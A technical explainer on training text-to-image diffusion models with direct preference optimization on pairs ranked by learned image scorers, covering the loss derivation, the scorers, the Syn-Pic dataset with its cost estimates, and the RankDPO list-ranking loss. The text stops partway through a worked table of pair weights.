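# Training image generators on preference pairs ranked by reward models

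## Preference pairs, image scorers and diffusion DPO

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, and many then tune it to produce pictures closer to what people like. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has become a common way to do this tuning. DPO trains the generator on preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt, with one marked as the winner and the other as the loser.

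People marked the preferred images in early preference-pair datasets. Researchers have since passed much of this work to image scorers, which many papers call reward models. A scorer is a trained network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number predicting how much people would like the image. Building a new dataset then takes computing time but no new annotation.

### What a diffusion generator learns

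Most of the generators in this field are diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to clean them. During training the developer takes a real image $x$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $t$ runs from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks the image and $\sigma_t$ strengthens the noise. The generator receives $x_t$ together with a numerical encoding $c$ of the prompt, and it predicts which noise went in. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction,

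$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2$$

with $\theta$ standing for the network's adjustable weights. Once the network predicts well at every noise level, it can produce new pictures. It starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and the prompt steers every prediction.

A generator's denoising error is smaller on the kinds of images it tends to produce than on images far from them. Diffusion DPO relies on this relationship.

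Some newer generators, including FLUX, learn by flow matching. They blend image and noise along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction from one to the other. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same DPO loss for diffusion and flow-matching models, but replaces the noise-prediction error with the flow-matching error when training flow-matching models.

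### From two scores to a labelled pair

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that turns two scores into the chance of a choice. For images $A$ and $B$ and a prompt $c$ it reads

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(A,c) - r(B,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability moves towards 1 as the gap in favour of $A$ widens. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to every image changes nothing, so a single score has no absolute meaning, and a 22 from one scorer says nothing about a 0.3 from another.

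Suppose a scorer gives image $A$ 22.5 and image $B$ 21.3 for the prompt "a red bicycle against a yellow wall". The gap is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the scorer predicts that people would choose $A$ about 77 times in 100. The dataset stores the prompt, $A$ as the winner and $B$ as the loser, but discards the probability. If $B$ had scored 22.4, the probability would have been 0.52, but the stored record would have been the same.

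People's choices roughly fit the formula, with less agreement when two generators are of similar quality. In *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), ten annotators ranked each group of images in the test set. They agreed on 65.2% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on 93.1% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an early OpenAI model. Even human labels are therefore noisy for images of nearly equal quality.

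### The diffusion DPO loss

The derivation begins with a goal that contains a reward. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, write it as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}[R(x,c)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the distribution of images from the generator under tuning, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that of the base model, a frozen copy from before tuning. The first term rewards images with a high $R$. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned generator has drifted from the base, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

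$$p^*(x|c) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal generator keeps the base model's distribution and multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The constant is awkward to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), who devised DPO for language models, put the tuned model in the place of $p^*$ and trained it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

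$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)$$

with $x^w$ for the winner and $x^l$ for the loser. The reward has vanished from the formula. Training needs the pairs, the model and its frozen copy.

A language model can compute the probability of a text word by word. Nobody can feasibly do the same for an image from a diffusion generator. Wallace and colleagues (2023) found the way round this and so gave the field diffusion DPO. They replaced each log-ratio with a comparison of denoising errors, which a generator yields at once. In the notation of Karthik and colleagues, one adds noise to an image and computes

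$$s(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c)\|^2$$

This $s$ is an error, so lower is better, and a negative value means that the tuned generator denoises the image better than the frozen one does. Its negative, $-s$, is the implicit reward, and it takes the place of $R$ inside the loss. (Lee and colleagues multiply by a further weight for the noise level, itself negative, so their version already carries the sign of a reward.) The result is

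$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x^w) - s(x^l)\,]\big)$$

The usable loss makes one approximation in addition to the substitution. The exact derivation averages over all noise levels inside the logarithm, while the usable loss samples one random noise level at a time and averages outside it. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, training minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss. Karthik and colleagues call this change a minor relaxation.

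Each training step needs the errors of both the tuned and the frozen generator on both the winner and the loser. In an invented example with the two bicycles, the tuned generator has an error of 0.118 on $A$ and the frozen one 0.120, so $s(A) = -0.002$. On $B$ the errors are 0.131 and 0.130, so $s(B) = 0.001$. With $\beta$ at 1,000, the expression inside the sigmoid is 3, the sigmoid is 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. Before the first step the two generators are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, regardless of how clear its label is.

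Yuan and colleagues note that a large $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to its base model. As the example shows, a tiny difference in error is then enough to saturate the sigmoid, after which the pair contributes almost no gradient.

Because the loss depends on the difference between the two changes in error, the generator can lower the loss on a pair by getting worse at both images, as long as it gets worse at the loser faster. If the error on the winner rises by 0.001 and the error on the loser rises by 0.004, the loss is the same 0.05.

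### The scorers and the people behind them

Five of the scorers that recur in this literature are built the same way. People compare images for the same prompt, and researchers then fine-tune a network that already relates images to text until its scores reproduce those choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry formula. The scorers differ in the network they start from and the people who made the comparisons.

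For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) put a free image generator on the web. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images and clicked the better one or declared a tie; the app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The researchers used these clicks to train PickScore, a version of CLIP, a network that maps texts and images to vectors so that matching ones lie close together. The score is the inner product of the two vectors times a learned scale. PickScore predicted users' choices on unseen prompts 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the prompt writers had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues also observed that PickScore sometimes ranks a prettier picture above one that is more faithful to the prompt.

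HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Contractors with no special training in art ranked groups of four images, and each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts, because the originals were biased toward certain styles. About 15% of them named one artist, Greg Rutkowski.

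*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds its scorer on BLIP, another pretrained image-and-text network. BLIP lets the text features attend to the image features before a small network produces the score. Annotators rated four to nine images per prompt for alignment with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. The scorer overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues had to freeze part of the network during training. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, which gives a rough ceiling for the scorer, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often.

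A single ranking mixes several judgements, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. Each annotator judged a pair on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall impression. Their scorer, MPS, extends CLIP by taking an extra input, a set of words such as "light", "color" and "clarity" that represents one kind of judgement. These words determine which parts of the prompt the image features attend to, so one network can give several scores.

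*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the five, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a much larger vision-language model, and trained it to return an average and a spread instead of a single score. The preference probability is the Bradley-Terry formula averaged over both images' score distributions, which reduces the effect of doubtful or mistaken labels. The data include 57,759 high-quality photographs to mark the top of the quality range. Annotator agreement averaged 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the data behind HPSv2.

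| Scorer | Built on | Human comparisons | Who chose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 | Users of a web app | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 | 57 contractors, 7 of them checkers | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 | Annotators from a data-labelling company | Xu and colleagues |
| MPS | CLIP with cross-attention | 918,315 | 198 crowd workers, 28 of them inspectors | Zhang and colleagues |
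| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users' own picks | Ma and colleagues |

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduces VQAScore, the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows the text of the prompt. The paper's own model for this, CLIP-FlanT5, was trained on 665,000 examples from public question-answering datasets and on no human preferences between generated images. VQAScore measures only whether the image matches the prompt.

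Preference scorers can be weak at matching images to captions when word order matters. Lin and colleagues tested several on Winoground, a benchmark of paired images whose captions use the same words in a different order. Random guessing gets a whole group (two images and their captions) right 16.7% of the time. ImageReward scored 12.8%, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%, while people scored 85.5%. A scorer that rates the same image higher whatever the caption scores zero on this test.

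*VILA* (2023) describes a model that scores the beauty of images. It learned from photographs paired with users' comments, and a small added module adapts it to AVA, a dataset of human ratings of photographs. Lee and colleagues point out that aesthetic scorers like this do not use the prompt.

UnifiedReward covers more tasks than the other scorers, since one model judges both the generation and the understanding of images and video. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) reports that training on these tasks jointly gives better results than VisionReward, which uses separate models for images and video. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a later version that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), UnifiedReward compresses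 a vision-language model's judgements into one number, which puts it further from human choices than PickScore or HPSv2.

Most of these scorers were trained on human choices, so their labels are indirectly human labels. When PickScore picks a winner in a new dataset, it applies preferences learned from the clicks of 4,375 people who compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its contemporaries. Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight GPUs, and most of the effort went into collecting the clicks. Datasets labelled by a scorer reuse that work, but they also carry over the effects of what was in the click data, including people's tastes in brightness and colour and some unsafe images.

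Ma and colleagues also argue that earlier scorers may judge newer generators badly because they were trained mostly on diffusion images of a narrow range of quality. Wu and colleagues had made nearly the same criticism of the scorers that preceded theirs two years before.

### Pick-a-Pic v2 and the turn to machine labels

Researchers usually compare datasets made with scorers to the human-labelled Pick-a-Pic v2, the enlarged release of the web-app data. Karthik and colleagues put it at about 58,000 prompts and 0.85 million pairs, while Kirstain and colleagues report more than a million examples. Ties, which have no winner, may account for some of the gap.

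Karthik and colleagues, citing other researchers, put the cost of Kirstain and colleagues' dataset at nearly 50,000 dollars, or about six cents a pair. This is probably an estimate of what the labels would cost to buy, since Kirstain and colleagues gathered the choices from volunteers rather than paid workers. Karthik and colleagues also object that the images measure 512 pixels a side, while most recent generators produce 1,024, and that such datasets go out of date as generators improve.

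The idea of using a model to label preferences came from work on language models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to a list of written principles, then trained another model on those choices. In *RLAIF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues (2023) compared such AI feedback directly with human feedback. Much less had been done with images. When Karthik and colleagues published their dataset in October 2024, they could cite only preliminary explorations, including one in the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

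### The shared recipe

The datasets that followed share four steps, which Lee and colleagues lay out in much this order.

1. Generate candidates. One generator with different random seeds, or several generators, produces a handful of images for each prompt.
2. Score them. One or more scorers rate every candidate against its prompt.
3. Select pairs or lists. The usual choice is the best and the worst candidate; some methods keep the whole ranked list.
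4. Train offline. The generator learns from the finished dataset, and no new images enter during tuning.

The third step affects how reliable the label is. Suppose the bicycle prompt has two further candidates, $C$ at 21.9 and $D$ at 20.4. The best and worst are now $A$ and $D$, the gap is 2.1, and the predicted chance that people prefer $A$ to the other image in the pair rises from 77% to 89%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring images gives the widest gap, and so the label least likely to be wrong according to the scorer's predictions. It doesn't protect against errors the scorer makes consistently.

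Scorers can also be used outside offline training. Xu and colleagues built ReFL, which passes the gradient of ImageReward's score into the generator. They found that in a 40-step denoising run, scores are uniformly low until about step 15 and reliably separate good images from bad ones only after step 30, so ReFL sends the gradient through a single, randomly chosen late step. Other groups use reinforcement learning, in which the generator keeps producing new images and the scorer keeps rating them. Both approaches run the scorer throughout tuning, and Karthik and colleagues stress how much computation and memory it takes to send gradients through the sampling process. Training on a fixed dataset avoids this overhead, but the pairs don't change as the generator's output moves away from the images in them.

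### Reward hacking and the benchmarks

Tuning an image generator against a scorer can lead to reward hacking, where scores rise but the images don't get correspondingly closer to what people want. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the gap between the behaviour people want and the behaviour the scorer has implicitly captured. Training moves the generator towards whatever scores well, including images that the scorer overrates.

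Ban and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on HPSv3 alone. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but faithfulness to the prompt fell by roughly 14%. They measured faithfulness with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each image. Offline DPO can fail in the same way, because its labels contain the scorer's errors. The drift penalty $\beta$ limits the damage, and many researchers hope that combining several scorers does too.

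Testing for reward hacking requires a measure other than the scorer that labelled the pairs. Human comparison is the most direct, and three public benchmarks of prompt-following are also used. GenEval uses short template prompts to check for single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colours and positions. T2I-CompBench tests whether colours, shapes and textures attach to the right objects, and whether the objects have the right relations to each other. DPG-Bench uses detailed prompts averaging about 70 words and breaks each into yes-or-no questions about the image.

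None of the three measures how attractive a picture is. DPG-Bench also no longer separates the strongest systems well. In 2026, Ban and colleagues tested eleven leading closed systems on it, and all scored between 0.89 and 0.97. The open generators in most tuning experiments started lower. Karthik and colleagues, using a different judge, measured 74.65 out of 100 for Stable Diffusion XL before tuning.

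## Syn-Pic: a dataset ranked by five scorers

Karthik and colleagues built Syn-Pic to find out whether scorers could replace the people who labelled Pick-a-Pic v2. They posted the preprint in October 2024 and published the paper a year later at ICCV, a computer vision conference. For each prompt, Syn-Pic has four generated images ranked entirely by scorers, with a number between 0 and 1 attached to each image.

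### Four generators and one list of prompts

Karthik and colleagues ran the 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 through four generators. SDXL and SD3-Medium belong to the Stable Diffusion line, PixArt-Sigma is a diffusion model built around a transformer, and Stable Cascade first works on a heavily compressed version of the picture and then fills in the detail. Each generator made one image per prompt, for a total of 232,000 images, compared with about 1.03 million in Pick-a-Pic v2.

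Reusing the prompts removes one possible difference between the two datasets, but any narrowness in the prompts carries over. Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so the prompts reflect what people who choose to try image generators ask for. Karthik and colleagues name this as a limitation and expect a wider range of prompts to produce better generators.

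Syn-Pic's images come from newer models than those in Pick-a-Pic, for which Kirstain and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of SDXL. Because Syn-Pic needs no annotators, anyone can replace its four generators with newer ones and rerun the process, which Karthik and colleagues propose as a remedy for outdated preference datasets.

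A list of four images contains six pairs, so Syn-Pic can supply up to 348,000 pairs. That is a little over a third of the 959,000 preferences that Karthik and colleagues count in Pick-a-Pic v2.

### Counting wins

Five scorers rate every image: HPSv2.1 (an updated release of HPSv2), MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward. Karthik and colleagues use several because some respond more to visual quality and others to the match between image and text, so their strengths may complement each other. They also expect the combination to make reward hacking less likely, because an image has to get high scores from several models at once.

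Because raw scores from different scorers aren't comparable, Karthik and colleagues count wins instead of averaging. For each scorer they compare every image with its three rivals, and an image earns a point whenever its score is higher. They then divide the points by the number of comparisons:

$$\phi(x^i) = \frac{C_i}{n\,(k-1)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of wins of image $i$, $n$ is the number of scorers and $k$ is the number of images for the prompt. With five scorers and four images, each image takes part in 15 comparisons.

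Take an invented case with the prompt "two dogs beside a green bus". Images $A$ and $B$ are handsome pictures that show only one dog. Images $C$ and $D$ show both dogs, less attractively. The wins might fall like this:

| Scorer | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PickScore | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MPS | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| VQAScore | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
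| Wins out of 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| $\phi$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The dataset stores the four images with the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the order of those values is the ranking. In elections, the same procedure is called the Borda count, where a ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

The count can also favor the wrong pictures. VQAScore, which measures only how well a picture matches the prompt, makes up one fifth of the count. In this example the other four scorers outweigh it, and the two pictures with a missing dog rank highest. This needn't happen often, since preference scorers also take the prompt into account, but nothing in the formula prevents it.

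The five votes are probably not fully independent, because three of the scorers started from CLIP and four learned from human comparisons. Where these scorers share a preference, for instance for saturated colour, adding their votes strengthens it.

Counting wins throws away the size of each win, as does storing a bare preference pair. Lee and colleagues later kept this information by averaging probabilities of winning. The number $\phi$ also rates an image only relative to the others in its list. Barring ties, the four values always add up to 2, so the best of four bad images can get 0.8 just as easily as the best of four good ones.

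### Two hundred dollars against fifty thousand

Karthik and colleagues estimate that Syn-Pic cost about $200 and Pick-a-Pic v2 cost $50,000. The two estimates use different kinds of assumptions.

The human annotation cost of $47,950 is based on 959,000 preferences at 5 cents each. With only the 0.85 million pairs that Karthik and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, the cost would be $42,500.

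The 5-cent figure comes from *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), in which Otani, Togashi and colleagues paid that much for a different task. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how real a single image seemed and how well it fitted the text. They took a median of 18 seconds, which works out at 10 dollars an hour. A side-by-side comparison might cost less than 5 cents, since Otani and colleagues thought comparisons were usually easier for annotators, although they decided against using them. It might also cost more, since a careful study would ask several people about each pair; Otani and colleagues collected three ratings per image.

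Prices vary widely in other studies. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) reports paying 2 cents per multiple-choice question. At that rate, the 959,000 preferences would cost about 19,000 dollars. *GenEval* (2023) reports spending 3,600 dollars on 6,000 annotations, or 60 cents each including platform fees, which would bring the total to about 575,000 dollars. Its annotators spent one to two minutes answering a series of questions about each image, so the lower price is a better estimate for a simple choice between two pictures.

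People would have to make 348,000 choices to label every pair in Syn-Pic, which would cost $17,400 at 5 cents per choice. That is a fairer figure to compare with the cost of machine labels for the same images.

Karthik and colleagues estimate that generating the images costs $185.60, or 0.08 cents per image, and that scoring them costs less than $20. Scoring is cheap because each of the five scorers needs only a few hours on one GPU. They estimate that having GPT-4o make the comparisons would have cost over $450 for image processing alone.

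The same paper reports that generating and labelling the dataset took 10 GPU-days (240 GPU-hours) on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 3.7 seconds per image. The $205.60 estimate is consistent with that time, but it assumes a low rental price of 86 cents per GPU-hour. At $3.50 an hour, the dataset would cost $840, which is still about a twentieth of the $17,400.

Neither total includes the human labelling used to train the scorers. The published training sets of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and MPS contain about 2.4 million human comparisons, which would cost some 122,000 dollars at the same 5 cents each. Some of this work took much more effort than a click. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues tested annotators against the researchers' own judgements before hiring them, and had inspectors double-check each annotation. Of the annotators they kept, 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

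Human choices also enter Syn-Pic through SD3-Medium, which generated a quarter of the images. Karthik and colleagues mention that this model had already gone through DPO on 3 million human preferences. PickScore was trained on an earlier release of Pick-a-Pic, so it has probably seen many of the Syn-Pic prompts, though with different images.

The 200 dollars is still accurate as the price of one more dataset, because the scorers are free to download and a team that reuses them doesn't pay for their labels again. But scorers become outdated, as datasets do, and replacing one requires new human labels.

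Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, make the dependence on human data their main reason for avoiding scorers. Labelling generated pairs with reward models, they argue, assumes that somebody already has a large set of human-labelled pairs, and they consider it more realistic to have only a small one. They also warn that synthetic labels can diverge from human judgement and make training unstable. Their own method uses cheap labels for every pair, taken from a general vision-language model or from the implicit reward of the generator under tuning, and corrects them with a few human ones:

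$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all pairs}}\big[\ell(\hat z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human-labelled pairs}}\big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

In this formula $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, $\hat z$ is the cheap label and $z$ is the human label. The second term estimates the error from the cheap labels by comparing the two losses on pairs that have both labels. If people label 1,000 pairs out of 10,000, each correction carries ten times the weight of an ordinary pair. On average the result equals the loss with human labels throughout, however inaccurate the cheap labels are, if the human-labelled pairs are representative of the rest. Pham and colleagues report results that match, and occasionally exceed, those from training on fully human-labelled data. They deliberately left PickScore and similar scorers out of their experiments, but the formula doesn't depend on where the cheap labels come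 from. Someone building a dataset like Syn-Pic could in principle buy a few thousand human labels and apply the same correction.

### What the labels contribute

To measure the effect of the labels, Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL with ordinary diffusion DPO on differently labelled data and tested each resulting model on the long prompts of DPG-Bench.

The evaluation used three measures. The DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) score and VQAScore both measure how well an image follows its prompt. For the DSG score, a model called mPLUG answers the benchmark's questions about each image, and the score is the percentage it gets right. Q-Align, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to rate images, scores visual quality from 0 to 1. None of the three assesses safety, which Karthik and colleagues leave to future work. They wrote of improving "performance and safety" in the preprint's abstract, but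 the ICCV abstract mentions only performance.

| How SDXL was tuned | DSG score | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic v2 with human labels | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, SDXL images only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
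| RankDPO, full Syn-Pic | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

The last two rows use RankDPO, the loss Karthik and colleagues designed for ranked lists, so they should be compared only with each other.

The random labels serve as a control. They raised the DSG score by 1.01 points, about a quarter of the 4.19 points that the five scorers gained. This is odd, because a random label ought to teach the generator nothing. Write $d$ for the difference between the two images in how far the tuned generator's denoising error has moved from the frozen copy's. If a coin decides which image wins, the expected loss on the pair is

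$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

This is smallest at $d = 0$, its value before training, so on average the loss keeps the generator where it started. With a finite dataset, the generator can still drift by fitting the particular coin flips it was given. That drift, or the variation in scores between training runs or between samples of test images, could account for one point.

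Karthik and colleagues call the gain from random labels minimal, and VQAScore did rise by only 0.09. The gain in DSG score from random labels is still a rough gauge of how far that score can move when the labels contain no information. HPSv2.1 labels raised the DSG score by 3.39 points, well above that gain. Using all five scorers instead of HPSv2.1 alone added another 0.80 points, which is less than random labels added. The ablation reports a single figure for each setting, with no measure of spread.

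The case for the ensemble is therefore weaker than the case for scorer labels in general. Karthik and colleagues write that combining the scorers improved the results further. The ensemble improved the DSG score, but it raised VQAScore by only 0.05 and did slightly worse on Q-Align than HPSv2.1 alone, at 0.81 against 0.83. The ensemble may still reduce reward hacking, as they argue, but these numbers can't confirm it because the experiment includes no human comparison between a generator tuned on one scorer and one tuned on five.

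### Scorer labels and human labels

Training on the five scorers' rankings raised the DSG score twice as much as training on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2, and used far fewer images. This doesn't show that scorers label better than people do, because the two rows differ in more than who did the labelling.

The two datasets differ first in their images. Those in Pick-a-Pic v2 are smaller than the images SDXL produces, and most come from weaker generators. Even a perfectly labelled pair of poor images only teaches SDXL to prefer the better one, and both may be worse than what it can already produce. Karthik and colleagues take the result as a sign that image quality is important, and don't claim that scorers judge better than people.

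The training may differ too. All three figures in the human-label row match those the paper gives elsewhere for DPO-SDXL, the model Wallace and colleagues tuned on Pick-a-Pic v2, so the row is probably that model and not a new run with the settings used for the other rows. The paper also lists different amounts of computing, 30 GPU-days for DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 and about 6 for RankDPO on Syn-Pic.

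*ViPO* (Li et al., 2026) provides some outside evidence that both the data and the training method matter. Li et al. describe Pick-a-Pic v2 as noisy, and by changing only the loss they raised SDXL's GenEval result by 2.32 points over ordinary diffusion DPO on such data. The human-label row could therefore have been higher with a loss better suited to the data. They also report that models trained on their newer, higher-quality dataset far outperform those trained on existing open datasets, which fits Karthik and colleagues' explanation of their result.

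Two further experiments would separate the effect of the scorers' labels from the effect of the newer pictures. People could label the pairs in Syn-Pic, or the five scorers could relabel the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, with the training settings unchanged. The ablation includes neither. Its random-label control rules out the simplest image-quality explanation, that DPO training on newer pictures helps regardless of the labels. But it can't show how much of the benefit from the scorers' labels depends on the pictures being newer.

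VQAScore is both one of the five labellers and one of the three evaluation measures, so a generator tuned on its labels could score well on it without following prompts any better. The effect looks small for ordinary DPO. Training on HPSv2.1 labels alone gave a VQAScore of 86.22, and adding the other four labellers, including VQAScore, raised it only to 86.27. The DSG score is still the safer measure because it relies on mPLUG, which had no part in the labelling.

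### Tuning SDXL on its own images

Karthik and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on using four generators. They made a similar dataset with SDXL alone, varying only the random seed between images, and trained on it with RankDPO. The DSG score rose 3.75 points to 78.40, compared with a rise of 4.61 points to 79.26 with the full dataset. The gain in VQAScore was about three quarters as large as with the full dataset. Q-Align rose from 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.81 with the full dataset.

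The differences between images within a list could explain this pattern. Four SDXL images generated from a prompt for two dogs and a bus often differ in whether both dogs appear, and a scorer that detects this can rank them usefully. They differ much less in style and finish because one model made them all. When the images come from four generators, they differ greatly in finish, so the scorers' ranking is partly a ranking of generators. SDXL can then learn to imitate whichever of the other generators scores highest.

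SD3-Medium is an unlikely source of the improvement in visual quality. Before tuning, it scored 0.67 on Q-Align, lower than SDXL, although its DSG score of 85.54 was far higher than SDXL's. If the gain came from imitation, the attractive images more likely came from PixArt-Sigma or Stable Cascade.

The SDXL-only result is perhaps the most practical one in the paper for developers tuning a generator. Karthik and colleagues conclude that developers can apply the method to any model using only that model's own images, and that images from other models are optional. If other models behave like SDXL, a developer without a better generator can still expect most of the improvement in prompt-following.

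## RankDPO: training on ranked lists

Syn-Pic stores four images per prompt in order of preference. Ordinary diffusion DPO can split this list into six preference pairs, but it weights them all equally. RankDPO, the loss that Karthik and colleagues designed for Syn-Pic, weights the pairs so that it penalizes mistakes at the top of the list more than mistakes further down.

The weights come from learning to rank, a field with roots in web search. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) had applied them to language models earlier the same year. In its example, three answers labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 have the same order as three labeled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so plain DPO, which uses only the order, treats the two lists identically.

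### From a list to a loss

RankDPO computes the quantity $s$ from the diffusion DPO loss for each image $i$ in a list. This value, $s_i$, is the change in denoising error relative to the frozen base model, so lower is better. The images in a list share one randomly chosen noise level $t$, but each has its own random noise $\epsilon_i$.

The labels supply two more numbers per image. The gain grows with the image's win share $\phi_i$, and the discount grows with its place $\tau_i$ in the list, where 1 is the best:

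$$G_i = 2^{\phi_i} - 1, \qquad D(\tau_i) = \log(1 + \tau_i)$$

The weight of a pair multiplies the difference in gain by the difference in reciprocal discount:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|(G_i - G_j)\,(v_i - v_j)\big|, \qquad v_i = 1/D(\tau_i)$$

The loss is the diffusion DPO loss summed over all pairs in the list, with each pair multiplied by its weight:

$$L = -\mathbb{E} \sum_{\phi_i > \phi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s_i - s_j\,]\big)$$

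In every term, $i$ is the winner and $j$ the loser. Karthik and colleagues instead write the sum over $i > j$, which is confusing because they also number the images from best to worst. Under that numbering, $i > j$ would make $i$ the worse image, and the loss would train the generator to denoise the worse image better. But they say they want the generator to denoise $i$ better than $j$, so $i > j$ must mean that $i$ ranks above $j$. Liu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by summing over pairs in which $i$ has the higher label.

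The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ equals the change in the ranking's discounted cumulative gain (DCG) if $i$ and $j$ swapped places, as multiplying out the terms shows. Search engineers use DCG, $\sum_i G_i / D(\tau_i)$, to grade rankings, and it is high when the best items are near the top.

Using the whole list also saves computation. For four images, the tuned generator and the frozen one each evaluate every image once, and all six pairwise comparisons reuse those eight evaluations. Training on the six pairs separately with DPO would take 24 evaluations.

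### The four-image example

The invented list for "two dogs beside a green bus" had win shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for images $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. Their gains are 0.741, 0.516, 0.320 and 0.149. With natural logarithms, the reciprocals of their discounts are 1.443, 0.910, 0.721 and 0.621. (Another base would rescale all the weights equally.)

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in $1/D$ | Weight | Share of total weight |
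|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 0.225 | 0.532 | 0.120 | 11% |
| $A$, $C$ | 0.422 | 0.721 | 0.304 | 28% |
| $A$, $D$ | 0.592 | 0.821 | 0.487 | 45% |
| $B$, $C$ | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.037 | 3% |
| $B$, $D$ | 0.367 | 0.289 | 0.106 | 10% |
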